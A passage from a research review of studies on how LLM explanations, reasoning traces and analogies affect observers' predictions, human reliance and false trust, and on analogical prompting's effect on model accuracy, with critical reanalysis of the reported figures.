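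More reasoning before the reply didn't help much. Raising Claude Sonnet 4.5 from no reasoning to high reasoning improved its score slightly, and any change for GPT-5.2 was within the margin of error. Among eight commercial models, longer traces were weakly associated with less helpful explanations (correlations between −0.02 and −0.06). Mayne and colleagues caution that harder questions may produce longer traces and also be harder for observers to predict.

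### Are these statements explanations at all?

Sarkar objects that models' statements about their own outputs are not explanations, wherever they appear. The objection is hard to dismiss if explanations are strictly defined as reports of the process that produced the answer. A model writes its explanation by next-token prediction, as it writes everything else, and nothing in that procedure makes it consult a record of what determined the answer. The greyish building is the sort of case we would expect on this view, because the model gives a plausible reason and misses the real one.

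The observer tests partly answer this question, because an explanation that improves predictions contains some information about the model's behaviour. But it might improve them only by adding context. Without an explanation, Mayne and colleagues' observers tended to expect too much change, predicting a different answer in 17% to 39% of the cases where the model had kept the same one. With an explanation, they made this error in 12% to 20% of those cases. Perhaps any sensible paragraph supporting the original answer would have had a similar effect.

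To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The table shows the observers' gains for the top three models in each family. The researchers calculated the differences before rounding.

| Family | With the model's own explanation (%) | With another family's explanation (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
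| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 | 2.7 |

A model's own explanation was better than another model's in every family, and none of the confidence intervals for the differences includes zero. But as in the Vienna study, another model's explanation produced about nine-tenths of the gain. Most of what observers learn from an explanation is information about the case that any capable model would have provided.

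The remaining advantage is small. The model's reasoning trace, which the other models never saw, may explain some of it but can't explain all of it, because the Gemma 3 models don't generate traces and GPT-5.2 had an advantage of 8.9 points with reasoning switched off. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged access to knowledge about themselves.

A less demanding interpretation is that the explanation and the later answer reflect the same tendencies because they come from the same model. A model that generally gives great weight to an employee's length of service will tend to mention it when explaining one case and act on it in the next, even if it doesn't observe its own computation. If so, Sarkar can be right that the explanation doesn't report the process behind a particular answer, but an observer can still use it to predict what the model will do next.

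## Does an explanation before or after the answer change readers' trust?

Readers accept more of a model's answers, including some wrong ones, when the answers come with an explanation. It is still unclear whether putting the explanation before or after the answer affects trust, because the experiments that varied its position also changed its length, its wording or the model that wrote it.

### Explanations raise reliance on right and wrong answers

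Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. People saw a reply to each question from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. Some replies gave only the answer, while others followed it with an explanation, links to sources, or both. The team generated the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when that answer was wrong. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

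| Theta's reply | Agreement when Theta was right (%) | Agreement when Theta was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2 | 78.2 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4 | 68.2 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9 | 76.9 |

An explanation without sources raised agreement by 11.0 percentage points when Theta was right and by 4.6 points when it was wrong. When people saw only the answer, they agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right. This happened because Kim and colleagues used only questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot had answered correctly, so many participants would have picked the wrong answer without any help. Agreement with Theta's wrong answers therefore overstates how much people relied on it.

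People found the explanations equally convincing for right and wrong answers. On a seven-point scale for how well the reply justified its answer, replies with an explanation scored 5.52 when Theta was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Replies without one scored 2.58 and 2.81. Explanations also reduced the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question, from 71.4% to 28.2% when Theta was right and from 65.3% to 27.6% when it was wrong.

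Sources were better at helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. Compared with the answer alone, they raised agreement with right answers by 6.2 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10.0. The links led to real, mostly accurate pages, so anyone who followed them had a good chance of finding the right answer. Only about a quarter of participants clicked a source for any given question.

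Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers also contradicted themselves, which gave readers a way to catch the error. In one, Theta claimed that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People relied less on wrong answers with contradictory explanations than on those with a consistent explanation or none. However, Kim and colleagues didn't assign the contradictions to questions at random. They happened to occur in ChatGPT's text, so those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

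According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues found that users overestimated models' accuracy when they saw the models' default explanations.

### When the reader knows something the model doesn't

Accepting more of a model's answers does little harm if the model has at least as much information as the reader. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested the case where the reader has more. Their 752 participants played hiring managers and earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision. Each candidate had scores for education, experience and personality fit, and personality fit counted most towards whether the candidate was a good hire.

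The AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro, never had the score for personality fit. Participants didn't see it either for the first 20 candidates. For the next 20, the researchers showed it to them and told them that the AI still lacked it. Participants made each decision alone first, then saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. One group saw no reasoning, another saw a brief version with one line of reasoning, and a third saw an extensive version that added two more lines of reasoning for the same recommendation.

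| Reasoning shown | Agreement when both had the same information (%) | Agreement when the person knew more (%) | Gain in accuracy from the extra score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7 | 77.3 | 18.2 |
| Brief | 90.0 | 81.3 | 16.2 |
| Extensive | 90.7 | 81.7 | 15.0 |

Once participants had the extra score, seeing the AI's reasoning raised their agreement with the AI by about four percentage points. The rise may look small because many first decisions already matched the AI's recommendation. If 70% matched, for example, a four-point rise would mean that participants switched to the AI's recommendation in about 13% of the remaining cases. Chen and colleagues call this agreement trust, but it measures reliance.

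The length of the reasoning made almost no difference (81.3% against 81.7%). Chen and colleagues had expected the longer version to have a larger effect because earlier research on persuasion generally found that more elaborate arguments are more convincing. In this study, readers seem to have responded to being shown reasoning, and two more lines of reasoning for the same recommendation added little.

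Chen and colleagues conclude that visible reasoning leads people to underuse what they know. The agreement figures support this, because people deferred more to a system they knew was missing an important score. The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. The gain in the last column is accuracy in the second half of the experiment minus accuracy in the first, so it can shrink because people did worse in the second half or better in the first. Chen and colleagues report that visible reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first half, when following the AI was a good strategy, so part of the smaller gain must come from a higher starting point.

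### False trust can fall while readers accept more wrong answers

Unlike those two studies, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* compared different kinds of explanation, using physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Researchers at Arizona State University recruited people who had finished high school, expecting that they could follow an explanation but not solve the problems themselves. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, as correct or incorrect, and earned a 25-cent bonus for every correct judgement.

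The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups of 25. Apart from a group that saw only the answer, each group saw a different kind of text with it:

- R1's full reasoning trace
- a summary of the trace by GPT-4o-mini
- a post-hoc explanation of why the answer was correct
- a two-sided explanation, with reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might not

A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the post-hoc and two-sided explanations. For the post-hoc explanations, V3 was prompted to explain why R1's answer was correct, even when that answer was wrong.

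False trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was 43.9% among the 25 people who saw post-hoc explanations and 47.3% among those who saw only the answer. The first group together accepted 74 of 100 right answers and 58 of 100 wrong ones. The second accepted 60.4% of right answers and 54.2% of wrong ones. Those percentages fit a group of 24 people, not the stated 25, who accepted 58 of 96 right answers and 52 of 96 wrong ones. The 47.3% is calculated from these counts.

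False trust was therefore 3.4 points lower with the post-hoc explanation. Readers accepted more wrong answers, but their acceptance of right answers rose more. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, false trust depends only on the ratio between the two acceptance rates. Readers accepted 1.11 right answers for every wrong one when they saw only the answer, and 1.28 when they also saw the explanation.

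Kim and colleagues' figures follow the same pattern. An explanation raised agreement with Theta's wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%, but false trust, calculated from the study's averages, fell from 53.8% to 51.4%.

Which group did better depends on how much harm a mistake does. For every 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the post-hoc explanation led readers to accept about 13.6 more right answers and 3.8 more wrong ones. At those rates, it was harmful overall only if the harm from accepting a wrong answer was more than about 3.6 times the benefit of accepting a right one. The explanation might therefore suit a student checking homework, but probably not an engineer checking a load calculation.

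False trust also depends on how often the model is right. If R1 had been right 90% of the time and readers had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as they did in the experiment, false trust would have been about 9% with the answer alone and 8% with the post-hoc explanation. False trust therefore works for comparing explanations within one experiment, but not between experiments where the model's accuracy differed.

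### Did reasoning traces mislead readers?

The table gives the results for all five groups. The last column is the acceptance rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong answers, so it would be zero for readers who couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones.

| Text shown | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | False trust (%) | Difference between acceptance rates (points) |
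|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4 | 54.2 | 47.3 | 6.2 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 74.0 | 58.0 | 43.9 | 16.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 43.6 | 15.0 |
| Full trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 41.9 | 21.0 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7 | 46.9 | 40.9 | 20.8 |

In the researchers' table, false trust was highest for the answer alone. In their introduction, however, they write that traces and post-hoc explanations "significantly increased false trust" compared with the answer alone. They acknowledge the table's result in a footnote and suggest that people with little knowledge of the subject couldn't judge a bare answer.

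Post-hoc explanations may lead readers to accept more wrong answers. Readers accepted 58.0% of wrong answers with a post-hoc explanation and 54.2% without one. With a full trace, the rate was 54.0%, almost the same as without one. The researchers describe traces as persuasive but not informative, yet people who saw a trace distinguished right from wrong answers as well as people who saw the two-sided explanation the researchers recommend.

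None of these differences is certain. If we treat all the judgements as independent, the difference in acceptance of wrong answers between any two groups has a standard error of about 7 points. The highest acceptance rate for wrong answers was only 3.8 points above the answer-only group's rate, and the lowest was 7.3 points below it. Neither difference is much larger than chance alone would produce. The increases in acceptance of right answers with traces and post-hoc explanations are more certain, at about twice their standard errors. However, the judgements weren't fully independent, because each person made eight, and the results section includes no significance tests.

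Half of the judgements also concerned the same four problems, because the researchers showed those to everyone and drew only the other four at random. Two of the fixed problems had wrong answers. If V3 wrote an unusually convincing defence of either wrong answer, that defence would have raised acceptance of wrong answers across the whole post-hoc group.

How much an explanation helped also depended on what the reader already knew. Before each answer, participants reported whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or couldn't solve the problem.

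| Text shown | Correct judgements, might solve it (%) | False trust, might solve it (%) | Correct judgements, couldn't solve it (%) | False trust, couldn't solve it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 47.4 | 51.0 | 46.7 | 54.3 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 61.0 | 37.3 | 51.2 | 53.6 |
| Summary of the trace | 51.8 | 44.9 | 57.0 | 48.1 |
| Full trace | 61.7 | 41.3 | 58.9 | 43.9 |
| Two-sided explanation | 64.0 | 35.7 | 56.7 | 45.9 |

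The post-hoc explanation barely helped people who couldn't solve the problem. The accuracy of their judgements was close to chance, and more than half of the answers they accepted were wrong. Perhaps they lacked the knowledge to spot a bad step in an argument that looked sound. People who thought they might solve the problem did much better with the same kind of explanation. These subgroups are smaller than the full groups, so their figures are even less certain.

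Participants also said that 83.0% of the post-hoc explanations helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with only 56.5% of the full traces. But V3 wrote the post-hoc explanations without any record of how R1 had reached its answers. The traces came from R1 itself, although they may not have been faithful either. Readers' sense of understanding tracked plausibility here, and it would be a poor guide to faithfulness.

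People accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they called its trace helpful and 35.6% of the time when they called it unhelpful. They judged the answer correctly less often when they called the trace helpful (55.8%) than when they called it unhelpful (66.7%). This doesn't show that helpful traces mislead people, because they rated the trace after judging the answer, and someone who had already decided that an answer was wrong may have marked its trace down for that reason.

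### Arguing for and against the answer

The two-sided explanation gave readers up to 250 words on why the answer might be correct, then up to 250 words on why it might be wrong. The researchers compare it to peer review, where a reviewer lists a paper's strengths and weaknesses and someone else makes the decision. Readers who saw the two-sided explanation accepted the fewest wrong answers of any group (46.9%) and had the lowest false trust (40.9%).

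Readers who saw the case against the answer don't seem to have simply become suspicious of everything, because they accepted more right answers than the answer-only group did (67.7% against 60.4%). Compared with the one-sided post-hoc explanation, the two-sided version lowered acceptance of right answers by 6.3 points and of wrong answers by 11.1.

The researchers describe the group that saw the two-sided explanation as the only one that accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer-only group. But the group that saw the summary of the trace also did so, accepting 66.0% of right answers and 51.0% of wrong ones. The two-sided explanation may be the better choice, but 25 people per group is too few to establish that.

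In the published example, R1 correctly solved an integral using a symmetry rule and integration by parts. V3's case against the answer listed possible mistakes, such as misapplying the symmetry rule or forgetting a factor of one-half, but none that R1 had made. A list like that could accompany almost any answer. When an answer is wrong, the case against it might identify the actual error, which would be far more useful. The results don't separate right answers from wrong ones, so they don't show whether readers benefited from specific criticism or from a general reminder that the answer could be wrong.

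The two-sided text was also up to twice as long as the one-sided explanation. Length didn't matter much in the hiring study, but those participants were weighing three scores rather than following a calculus proof. A 500-word explanation that argued only for the answer would make a better comparison.

### A long trace before the answer or a summary with it

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) measured self-reported trust as well as performance in a much larger experiment. Their 559 participants each solved ten logic problems like those in the American law school admission test, with an AI chat beside the questions. One group saw only the model's final answers. Another saw a full reasoning trace first and had to press a button to reveal the answer. The last group saw a short summary of the reasoning and the answer in one message.

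| Measure | Answer only | Full trace, then answer | Summary with answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |

Seeing either a full reasoning trace or a summary raised people's trust by about a quarter of a standard deviation or slightly more. Trust was almost identical in the two groups (p = 0.94). The summary didn't improve performance, and people who saw the full trace solved fewer problems than either of the other groups. Fernandes and colleagues had predicted that both would help people solve more problems.

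People who saw the full trace did worse but believed they had solved about as many problems as the other groups. They overestimated their score by 2.4 problems, compared with 1.7 for people who saw only the answer. Some may have let the model solve the problems for them. In written comments, 35.3% described using it as their main source of answers, compared with 27.5% of those who saw summaries. The model scored 5 on the ten problems, so copying its answers would have moved people's scores towards 5.

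The team also tested whether trust explained the overestimates. People who saw reasoning found the exchange more interesting and enjoyable, and enjoyment predicted how much they overestimated themselves. Trust also predicted this, but not once the analysis included enjoyment. Fernandes and colleagues take this as a sign that fluent text makes people feel competent. But trust and enjoyment were strongly correlated (r = 0.65), and participants rated both after finishing the task, so the analysis isn't enough to establish which caused the overestimates.

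The full trace appeared before the answer and the summary beside it, but position wasn't the only difference between the groups. The full trace was also longer, came from a different model, and was shown to the group with the extra button. OpenAI's GPT-5 produced the summaries and the bare answers, but its full traces aren't available, so the team used the smaller gpt-oss-20b for the full-trace group. The team chose problems on which both models scored the same, but the models could still differ in how clearly they wrote and how they responded to follow-up questions. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge these problems and call for experiments that separate these factors.

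The experiment also had no group that saw reasoning after the answer. In the summary group, the summary came before the answer in the same message. The full-trace and summary groups differed in whether people had to ask for the answer, but both could read the reasoning first.

The clearest comparison is between the summary and the answer alone, because GPT-5 produced both. In that comparison, a short account of the reasoning raised trust without helping people solve more problems. Fernandes and colleagues argue that the button, if it had any effect, should have helped the full-trace group by giving them a chance to think before seeing the answer. That makes the group's poor performance more surprising, but it is still unclear whether the length of the trace or the change of model caused it.

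### Six ways of presenting the reasoning

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, September 2026) removed one of those problems by using a single model. GPT-5 answered 140 problems in six formats, and the study kept the 27 that the model answered correctly in all six. The formats were a direct answer, ordinary step-by-step reasoning, a plan followed by its execution, a series of smaller questions that led to the answer, the majority result from several attempts, and a solution based on a reusable template.

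Each of the 50 participants saw all six formats for three problems. For one problem, they looked for errors that the researchers had inserted into some of the texts. For another, they rated how much they would rely on the reasoning. Lim and colleagues call these ratings reliance, but they are closer to trust because participants only stated an intention and didn't have to act on it.

| Format | Would rely on it (1 to 5) | Saw an error in a correct text (%) | Found the inserted error (%) | Preferred overall (%) |
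|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3.32 | 12.5 | 60.0 | 6 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4.04 | 7.7 | 95.5 | 22 |
| Majority of several attempts | 3.37 | 12.5 | 73.2 | 0 |
| Plan, then execution | 3.88 | 19.2 | 57.1 | 26 |
| Smaller questions | 3.52 | 20.8 | 90.5 | 22 |
| Reusable template | 3.54 | 17.4 | 52.2 | 14 |

People rated step-by-step reasoning highest for reliance and also found errors in it most often. A plan followed by its execution was the most popular format overall, but people found only 57.1% of the errors in it. Lim and colleagues conclude that people's preferences don't match what helps them check an answer.

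The error-finding result is more convincing than the preferences. The most popular format beat step-by-step reasoning by only two votes out of 50. The rates for imaginary errors also come from few judgements, because each person looked for errors in only one problem. The 7.7% and 20.8% in the table are consistent with 2 out of 26 and 5 out of 24, a difference of three judgements. But readers found 95.5% of inserted errors in one format and 57.1% in another, which is unlikely to be chance, though the errors may have been easier to find in some formats.

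This study doesn't isolate the effect of position either. The direct answer came from a prompt that asked for no reasoning, so comparing it with step-by-step reasoning tests the effect of including reasoning, not the effect of its position. Each format also had its own prompt, and Lim and colleagues acknowledge that differences in length, wording and detail may account for some of the results.

### Testing position alone

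A model may write its explanation before or after its answer, and that order affects how it produces both texts. The interface can display them in either order, regardless of which the model wrote first. For instance, a chat application could generate the reasoning first but put the answer at the top of the screen. A researcher can therefore move the same explanation above or below the same answer without changing a word.

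None of the experiments described here compared the same explanation before and after the same answer. Kim and colleagues always put the explanation after the answer. In the false trust study, readers accepted 54.0% of wrong answers with traces and 58.0% with post-hoc explanations. This small difference could reflect the author or the content, because R1 wrote the traces and V3 wrote the post-hoc explanations. Sharma and colleagues compared explanations before and after a headline, but each prompt could also produce a different headline. A 2026 fact-checking study by Sun, Wei and colleagues found no significant effect of when the reasoning appeared.

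Showing the explanation before the answer could raise or lower readers' trust. Someone who sees the answer first may read the explanation as support for a conclusion they have already accepted. Someone who reads the explanation first can notice a bad step before seeing the answer, and Fernandes and colleagues designed their button to encourage this kind of independent thinking. But readers could also follow a fluent argument without questioning it, so that the answer seems obvious by the time they reach it. In a short reply, the order may hardly matter, because people can see both parts at once and may look for the answer first.

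To test directly whether the order affects trust, researchers would show everyone the same answers, half of them wrong, and randomly place each explanation above or below its answer. They would record whether readers accept each answer and separately ask how much they trust the model. They would also need to decide whether to hide the answer until people have read the explanation, because readers could otherwise look at the answer first.

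Such a test would need far more people than most of these studies had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $\delta$ between two acceptance rates near $p$, at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs roughly

$$n=\frac{2\times 2.8^2\times p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

judgements. If readers accept about 55% of wrong answers, detecting a difference of 10 points takes about 390 judgements of wrong answers per version, and detecting 5 points takes about 1,550. With four wrong answers per person, that means about 97 people per version for the larger difference and 390 for the smaller one, and somewhat more if each person's judgements tend to be similar. The false trust study had 100 such judgements in its largest groups, enough to detect a difference of about 20 points reliably.

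## Does reasoning through a related domain help?

Prompting a model to recall and solve similar problems made several 2023 models a few percentage points more accurate. But in a later experiment on mathematics, results were better when the recalled problems were unrelated to the question. In a 2024 experiment with human readers, adding an analogy to an AI's explanation didn't improve people's understanding, and they followed less of the AI's good advice.

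The name "cross-domain explanation" could cover two different uses of a related domain. A model may use a related problem to find its answer, whether or not the reader understands that problem, or it may use an analogy to explain an answer it already has. A reader can learn from an analogy that played no part in producing the answer, so evidence about one use is of little help in judging the other.

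### What has to match

According to structure-mapping theory, which Gentner and Forbus (2025) describe, people understand an analogy by finding relations that two situations share. One of their examples compares discarding key parts of the US Voting Rights Act, because discrimination seems to be under control, with throwing away an umbrella. An umbrella and a law are very different things, but both situations involve the mistake of removing a protection because it is working.

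*Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) divides analogical reasoning into steps, using the comparison "planet is to sun as electron is to nucleus". *Retrieval* means searching memory for something else that revolves around a centre, such as an electron or a satellite. *Mapping* means pairing the planet with the electron and the sun with the nucleus, because the two members of each pair have the same role. People may also redescribe one side to improve the match, for example by treating all the electrons in an atom as one group. A language model retrieves mostly from what it learned in training, and the survey calls retrieval a large challenge.

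### Recalling similar problems before solving a new one

Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners*, turned this idea into a technique called *analogical prompting*. They use a single prompt to have the model recall three to five problems that are relevant to the new one and different from each other, solve each, and then solve the new problem.

In one of their examples, an airline sets aside three steak meals and three fish meals for a crew of six and hands them out at random. What is the probability that both pilots get fish? GPT-3.5 first recalled a bag with five red balls and three blue ones, from which someone draws two balls without putting the first one back. The chance that both are red is $\frac58\times\frac47$. It then wrote and solved two more problems of the same kind, and used the same method for the pilots:

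$$\frac36\times\frac25=\frac15$$

The fish meals correspond to the red balls and the pilots to the two draws. The important relation is that each draw leaves one fewer item to choose from.

The recalled problems come before the answer, like a pre-hoc explanation, so they can change it. But they don't give a reason for the answer, and they don't come from a distant field. For a probability problem about meals, the model recalled a probability problem about balls.

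The table compares this technique with a "think step by step" prompt and with fixed worked examples, either written by people or taken from the dataset. MATH is a set of high-school competition problems. BIG-Bench is a large collection of varied tasks, and its row shows the average over five reasoning tasks.

| Task | Model | Step-by-step prompt (%) | Fixed worked examples (%) | Recalled problems (%) |
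|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 | 75.8 | 76.7 | 77.8 |
| GSM8K | PaLM 2 | 78.2 | 80.7 | 81.7 |
| GSM8K | text-davinci-003 | 50.3 | 54.0 | 61.0 |
| MATH | GPT-3.5 | 33.9 | 34.9 | 37.3 |
| MATH | PaLM 2 | 29.8 | 34.3 | 34.8 |
| BIG-Bench | GPT-3.5 | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.2 |

Recalled problems did best in every row, though some leads over fixed examples are small. The full GSM8K test has about 1,300 questions, so a lead of one point could easily be chance. The largest gain on GSM8K, by text-davinci-003, is also harder to interpret because only that model received a demonstration of how to recall problems.

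Asking a model to recall and solve similar problems before answering works only if the model can solve the problems it recalls. Yasunaga and colleagues compared this technique with retrieving similar solved problems from the GSM8K training set. The weaker text-davinci-001 scored 9% with its own problems and 11% with retrieved ones, while text-davinci-003 scored 61% with its own and 57% with retrieved ones.

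Models also tended to recall problems that only looked similar. One programming task asks where to split a sequence of ones and twos so that both parts have the same product. Without further guidance, models tended to recall palindrome problems, which also involve sequences but need a different method. Yasunaga and colleagues therefore had the model name the core concept and write a short tutorial on it before recalling problems. On a set of competitive programming problems, GPT-3.5 solved 9% at the first attempt with the step-by-step prompt, 13% with recalled problems, and 15% with both the tutorial and recalled problems.

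The team read 50 correct and 50 incorrect solutions to mathematics problems to see whether good examples led to good answers. GPT-3.5 had recalled relevant examples and solved them correctly in 35 of the correct cases and 28 of the incorrect ones. That difference is only about 1.5 times its standard error, and harder questions may lead to both worse examples and worse answers. In the other 15 correct cases, the model's examples were irrelevant or wrong.

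### Replacing the related problems with unrelated ones

If examples help because they are related to the question, unrelated examples should help less. Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Relevant or Random* by changing a few words of the prompt. In one version, they asked the model for related problems, as before. In the others, they asked for problems that were "not applicable" to the question, random problems of the same type, random problems of a different type, or random biology problems.

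For a question about adding numbers in base 7, the related example was another puzzle about number bases. Unrelated examples included finding $x$ in $2x+5=10$, baking chocolate chip cookies, and photosynthesis in plants. The table shows GPT-3.5's accuracy, averaged over three runs. The last column covers five tasks from BIG-Bench Hard.

| Examples the model recalled | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) | BIG-Bench Hard (%) |
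|---|---|---|---|
| Related | 71.5 | 33.3 | **63.2** |
| Not applicable | 75.5 | 36.1 | 61.9 |
| Random, same type | 75.1 | **36.3** | 60.4 |
| Random, different type | **76.3** | 34.1 | 56.4 |
| Random, biology | 75.3 | 34.6 | 61.7 |

On both mathematics sets, every kind of unrelated example led to higher scores than the related ones. The gap on GSM8K is about 4 points across 1,500 questions and is unlikely to be due to chance. The same pattern held with a reworded prompt, with three examples instead of five, and with two Llama models. GPT-3.5 also followed the instructions, since its related examples averaged 0.48 on a measure of similarity in meaning to the mathematics questions, compared with 0.09 for its biology examples.

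Related examples scored highest on BIG-Bench Hard, but their lead over "not applicable" ones was only 1.3 points, which is within noise for a test of this size. Relatedness can't explain the other differences in scores either. Random examples of a different type scored 5.3 points lower than biology examples, though both are unrelated to the questions. On a task about working out when someone was free to go somewhere, the scores were 44.3% with the random examples and 57.1% with the biology examples.

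### Correct examples and related examples

Related problems may have done badly as examples because they were harder to solve. Qin and colleagues checked 50 recalled MATH examples of three kinds by hand. GPT-3.5 had correctly solved 62% of the related ones, 72% of the "not applicable" ones and 86% of the random ones of the same type. The original comparison therefore varied the examples' correctness as well as their relevance.

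To separate these, Qin and colleagues put the examples from GPT-3.5's replies into its prompt, so that they could change the answers without changing the problems. One version kept GPT-3.5's own answers, another used GPT-4's answers, which were mostly correct, and a third used random numbers. The table shows accuracy on MATH.

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5's answers (%) | GPT-4's answers (%) | Random numbers (%) |
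|---|---|---|---|
| Related | 37.0 | 44.4 | 36.0 |
| Not applicable | 39.8 | 41.2 | 38.0 |
| Random, same type | 39.2 | 40.0 | 37.8 |

Qin and colleagues conclude that accuracy, not relevance, is the key factor on mathematics. The table only partly supports this. On MATH, once most of the answers were correct, the related examples scored 3.2 points higher than the "not applicable" ones and 4.4 higher than the random ones. GPT-3.5 may therefore have benefited from related problems when it didn't have to solve them itself. The evidence is weak, because those leads are only 1.0 to 1.4 times their standard error if each score comes from a separate sample of 500 problems. On the easier GSM8K questions, the three scores with GPT-4's answers were nearly identical (75.2%, 75.6% and 75.6%).

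The correctness of the examples' answers also had a limited effect. Replacing them with random numbers lowered scores by 1.0 to 1.8 points on MATH and 1.2 to 3.6 on GSM8K. We would expect a much larger drop if the model had been copying its method from the examples' results.

The experiment also had no version without examples, because Qin and colleagues relied on the 2023 finding that related examples beat the usual prompts. It therefore can't show whether the unrelated examples helped or had no effect. In the 2023 results, GPT-3.5 scored 75.8% on GSM8K with a step-by-step prompt and no examples, about the same as it later scored with unrelated ones. The test questions differed and the model may have changed, but these figures suggest that the unrelated examples didn't help and that badly solved related problems lowered accuracy.

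So the control rules out the simple explanation that a model does better on mathematics just because it thinks of something similar. A stronger model, which makes fewer mistakes in its examples, might still benefit from using related ones.

### What later work adds

*Enhancing Reasoning with Collaboration and Memory* (2025) found that whether analogical prompting beats chain-of-thought prompting depends on the task. Analogical prompting generally did better on questions about coloured objects, and especially on FOLIO, a test of logical deduction in ordinary language. Chain-of-thought did better at tracking objects as people swap them. Analogical prompting worked about as well when the model retrieved examples it had written for earlier questions as when it wrote new ones each time.

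*Not the Example, but the Process* (2026) argues that the benefit comes more from creating the examples than from the examples themselves. Qin and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this. They had GPT-3.5 write one set of random mathematics problems and one of biology problems, checked both by hand, and reused each set for every question, so the model no longer created examples before answering. It scored 75.7% on GSM8K and 36.8% on MATH with the mathematics problems, and 77.9% and 34.9% with the biology problems, slightly higher than when it wrote new examples of the same kind for each question. However, the fixed examples were all correct, which could have made up for a loss from not creating them.

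Scoring can also distort the comparison. *ReasonLab* (2026), which applies analogical prompting to ten multiple-choice datasets, says answer extraction matters most for this technique. Each reply contains three other questions and their answers before the answer to be scored, so a program can easily extract the wrong one.

Reasoning models may already recall similar problems in their traces without being prompted to. A researcher would need to count how often they do this to measure what an instruction to recall them adds.

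### Analogies that explain an AI's decision

An analogy can also help a reader understand an explanation. *Opening the Analogical Portal to Explainability* (He, Balayn and colleagues, 2024) studies explanations of image classifiers, which point to features that most people have never heard of. For example, a system may report prostate cancer because a tissue sample has "cribriform and fused glands". The researchers compare this to recognising a unicorn by its horn. The reader still doesn't know what a cribriform gland is, but learns how strongly it counts as evidence. The article extends the team's 2022 paper, *It Is like Finding a Polar Bear in the Savannah!*, whose title is an analogy for something that hardly ever occurs.

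One hundred crowd workers, rather than a language model, wrote these analogies by filling in templates such as "This is like [A] is definitely a sign of [B]". The team then tested some of the analogies on 280 people, nearly all with little medical knowledge, who judged whether 14 skin lesions were benign or malignant. Each person decided alone, saw the AI's prediction, and then decided again, earning 10 pence for every correct decision. The AI misclassified four of the 14 lesions.

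One group saw only the verdict. A second group also saw each relevant feature with a label such as "strong evidence". A third group saw a sentence instead, such as "Streaks - type 1 is definitely a sign of malignant." A fourth group saw that sentence followed by an analogy, such as a beak being a definite sign of a bird. A fifth group could press a button to see the analogy.

He and colleagues measured understanding by asking people afterwards which features pointed to each diagnosis and scoring their choices from 0 to 1. They measured reliance in the cases where a person's first decision differed from the AI's. In those cases, people should switch to the AI's answer if it was right and otherwise keep their own.

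| Shown with the verdict | Understanding | Switched when the AI was right (%) | Kept their answer when the AI was wrong (%) | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not measured | 53 | 32 | 63 |
| Feature and label | 0.55 | 49 | 48 | 64 |
| Full sentence | 0.58 | 70 | 35 | 65 |
| Sentence and analogy | 0.56 | 54 | 39 | 62 |
| Sentence, analogy on request | 0.52 | 58 | 43 | 63 |

The analogies didn't improve understanding, and the differences between groups were well within chance (p = 0.616). The third and fourth groups saw the same sentences and differed only in the analogy, so comparing them shows its effect on reliance. People switched to the AI's right answer in 54% of cases with the analogy and 70% without it, a significant difference. The groups didn't differ significantly in how often people kept a right answer against wrong advice (p = 0.187), so the analogies didn't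 clearly protect people from the AI's mistakes. Final accuracy was about the same in every group.

That 70% may be partly luck. People in the fifth group saw the same sentence unless they pressed the button, yet they switched in only 58% of cases.

The team had also expected analogies to reduce mental effort, but people who saw any explanation reported more effort and took longer to decide than people who saw only the verdict. People who could request analogies were slowest, averaging 658 seconds for the 14 lesions, compared with 575 for those who saw the sentence alone.

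Only 24.5% of people who always saw the analogies found them helpful, compared with 51.6% of those who could request them. People who found them more helpful also trusted the AI more (correlations of about 0.3), but their opinion of the analogies didn't predict how they relied on the AI.

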